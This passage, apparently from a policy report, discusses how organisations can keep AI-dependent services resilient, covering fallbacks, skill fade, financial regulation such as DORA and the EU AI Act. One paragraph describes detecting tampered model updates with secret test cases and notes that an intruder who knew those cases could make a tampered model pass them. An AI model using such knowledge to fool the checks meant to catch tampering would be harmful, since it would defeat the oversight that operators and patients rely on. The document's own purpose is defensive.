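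Hard limits may also last longer than monitoring as attackers improve. Nagaraj and Lee model an arms race in which both sides use AI. If a designer removes a dangerous ability completely, attackers cannot regain it by becoming more skilled, whereas a monitoring system has to keep improving to remain as effective. This assumes that the attacker cannot change the limit. An intruder who gains administrator rights may be able to raise a payment cap, so the people who manage the AI should not also be able to change the cap.

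An enforced delay has to last longer than it takes to detect the attack, and attackers can plan around it. In February 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's credentials to order nearly $1 billion in transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent the orders just before the Bangladeshi weekend, and the New York bank was closed when officials in Dhaka tried to reach it. Most of the transfers failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, where the following Monday was a public holiday. A 24-hour hold would have run out over the weekend, but a hold that counted only days when banks in all three countries were open would have had a better chance of stopping the theft.

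### Monitoring across organisations

Most computer monitoring is designed to detect outages rather than subtle faults. Shelby gives the example of a credit model that becomes steadily less accurate as a bank moves into a new group of customers. The model still answers every application on time, so the monitoring shows no problem. Shelby recommends checking the model's inputs and outputs, testing it on cases with known answers, and deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure.

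A vendor could run 500 past triage cases through its model every night. If five of them had the chest-pain pattern, the tampered update would get all five wrong on the first night, so the test would reveal the tampering about as quickly as pooled counting would. The hospitals wouldn't have to share any current patients' records. But an intruder who knew the test cases could make the update handle those five correctly, so the vendor would have to keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly. When customers use a model over the internet, the provider may also change it without telling them.

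Sharing incident reports can reveal a common supplier behind problems that look unrelated. European financial firms must now report serious technology incidents to their supervisors. Outside companies caused about a third of the failures in the first annual report on those incidents, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The figure supports watching suppliers closely, but it includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it probably misses most errors without obvious symptoms. Pooling more detailed records raises privacy problems, and hospitals may hesitate to show their mistakes to competitors.

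### Critical systems and tested fallbacks

No organisation can prepare a fallback for every piece of software it uses. Shelby proposes an *AI Resilience Framework* to help decide which software needs one. A firm lists the AI systems behind each important service and asks how badly the service would suffer without each one. It then asks whether it could switch to another model, continue in a reduced form such as manual work, or would have to stop the service.

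The answers place each system in one of four tiers. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Tier | Type of dependence | Hospital example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no workable alternative | Triage model where nurses no longer rate patients themselves | Inform the board, seek assurances from the vendor, plan an exit and build an alternative |
| 2 | Critical, with an alternative | The same model where nurses still practise manual triage | Rehearse the alternative regularly |
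| 3 | Not critical, with no alternative | Unique tool that predicts demand for meals | Watch for wider use that makes it critical |
| 4 | Not critical and easy to replace | Assistant that drafts newsletters | Ordinary monitoring |

The same model can be in Tier 1 or Tier 2 depending on the staff around it. Shelby warns that a bank with an AI assistant and a call centre may be tempted to shrink the call centre until it can no longer take over. The bank's records would still list the call centre as a fallback. A firm should also add up everything it gets from each provider, because several unimportant uses of one model can together make the firm seriously dependent on it.

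The framework is useful for finding neglected dependencies, but Shelby has tested it only on three made-up cases. It is also better suited to outages than to integrity attacks, because a fallback doesn't help until the hospital knows it needs one.

Shelby says a real fallback requires enough staff to do the work, and that they must still be able to do it without the AI and must practise. If rating a patient takes two minutes with the AI and five without it, a department with 200 patients a day needs ten extra hours of nursing time. A drill on a quiet Sunday with two experienced nurses won't show whether the department can find those hours on a busy Monday.

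Skills can fade quickly. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Such a decline would leave doctors less able to work without AI just when a hospital needed them to.

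When ransomware hit the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants switched to manual operation, and retired workers came back to help. A company can return to manual operation only while people who remember the old methods are still around. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) warns that training for a profession could collapse if employers assume that AI will soon replace it permanently. Price proposes a reserve of critical workers, which would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong.

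An AI service can also become unavailable without an attack or a fault. Raconteur's *banking on ai resilience* reports that the British government's AI adviser described UK banks' restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model as a wake-up call. The article urges banks to plan for the possibility that a provider changes its terms or cuts them off.

On 3 December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Load-Bearing*, a broader set of proposals for infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) urge governments and companies to build in protections now, before AI becomes so embedded that changing course is impractical or too expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and took on security problems that they still have. They expect AI to replace workers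 gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in during a failure. They also point out that AI itself depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If AI helps run a power grid that supplies its own data centres, for example, engineers may have to restart the grid without it.

Pendleton and colleagues think the current wave of investment is large enough to pay for such protections. That is plausible for new data centres and control systems, but less so for a small water company that buys a finished product and has little influence over its design. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky recommends mapping the systems that make AI possible, strengthening them and testing whether a failure in one would cause others to fail.

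### Financial rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and report incidents. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, based on its importance to the financial system and how easily firms could replace it.

European regulators designated 19 suppliers for oversight in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. No dedicated AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the list by early December 2026. Google is an important AI developer, but it is listed under the name of its cloud business. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries,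 who helps lead the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

Designation would give supervisors only limited control. They can inspect a critical supplier, make recommendations and fine it for withholding information, but they can't fine it simply for rejecting their advice. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using the supplier, but this would be hard if most banks depend on it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that supervisors' control over cloud providers may be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

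Britain has a similar regime for *critical third parties*. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. In July 2026 Shelby said commentators still expected major AI and cloud companies to be designated. British firms must also set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate. Many express this limit as a length of time, so a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers may not breach it.

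### Medicine, defence and other uses

The EU's AI Act covers more industries and explicitly requires developers of high-risk systems to protect them against poisoned data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause errors. High-risk systems include those for emergency triage and credit scoring. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers the revised dates in its third-quarter update.

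The EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them since August 2025. This requirement covers OpenAI and Anthropic, even though financial supervisors don't oversee them directly. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

In the United States, a law that took effect in 2023 requires makers of new internet-connected medical devices to have a plan for fixing security flaws and to list the software components inside. The list helps a hospital check whether two products share a library. But the law doesn't cover older devices unless their makers apply to change them. Congress has also exempted some decision-support software if a clinician can review the basis for its advice. That exemption relies on clinicians to catch errors, which they often failed to do in the experiments with planted mistakes.

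American defence policy treats the security of AI systems and human control over weapons as separate subjects. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of its AI. The directive on autonomous weapons still leaves out systems that only recommend targets. Better cybersecurity would make it harder for an intruder to plant a false record, but it would not have corrected the outdated record in the Minab case. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* mainly covers outages, and calls uninterrupted computing power for government AI a national security priority.

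The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration in October for mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy and healthcare, arguing that existing rules don't adequately manage sector-wide risks. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) says designation would give the industry access to federal security help, but that agencies might disagree about which should lead. Designation alone would not require an AI vendor to separate its customers, stage its updates or keep a fallback.
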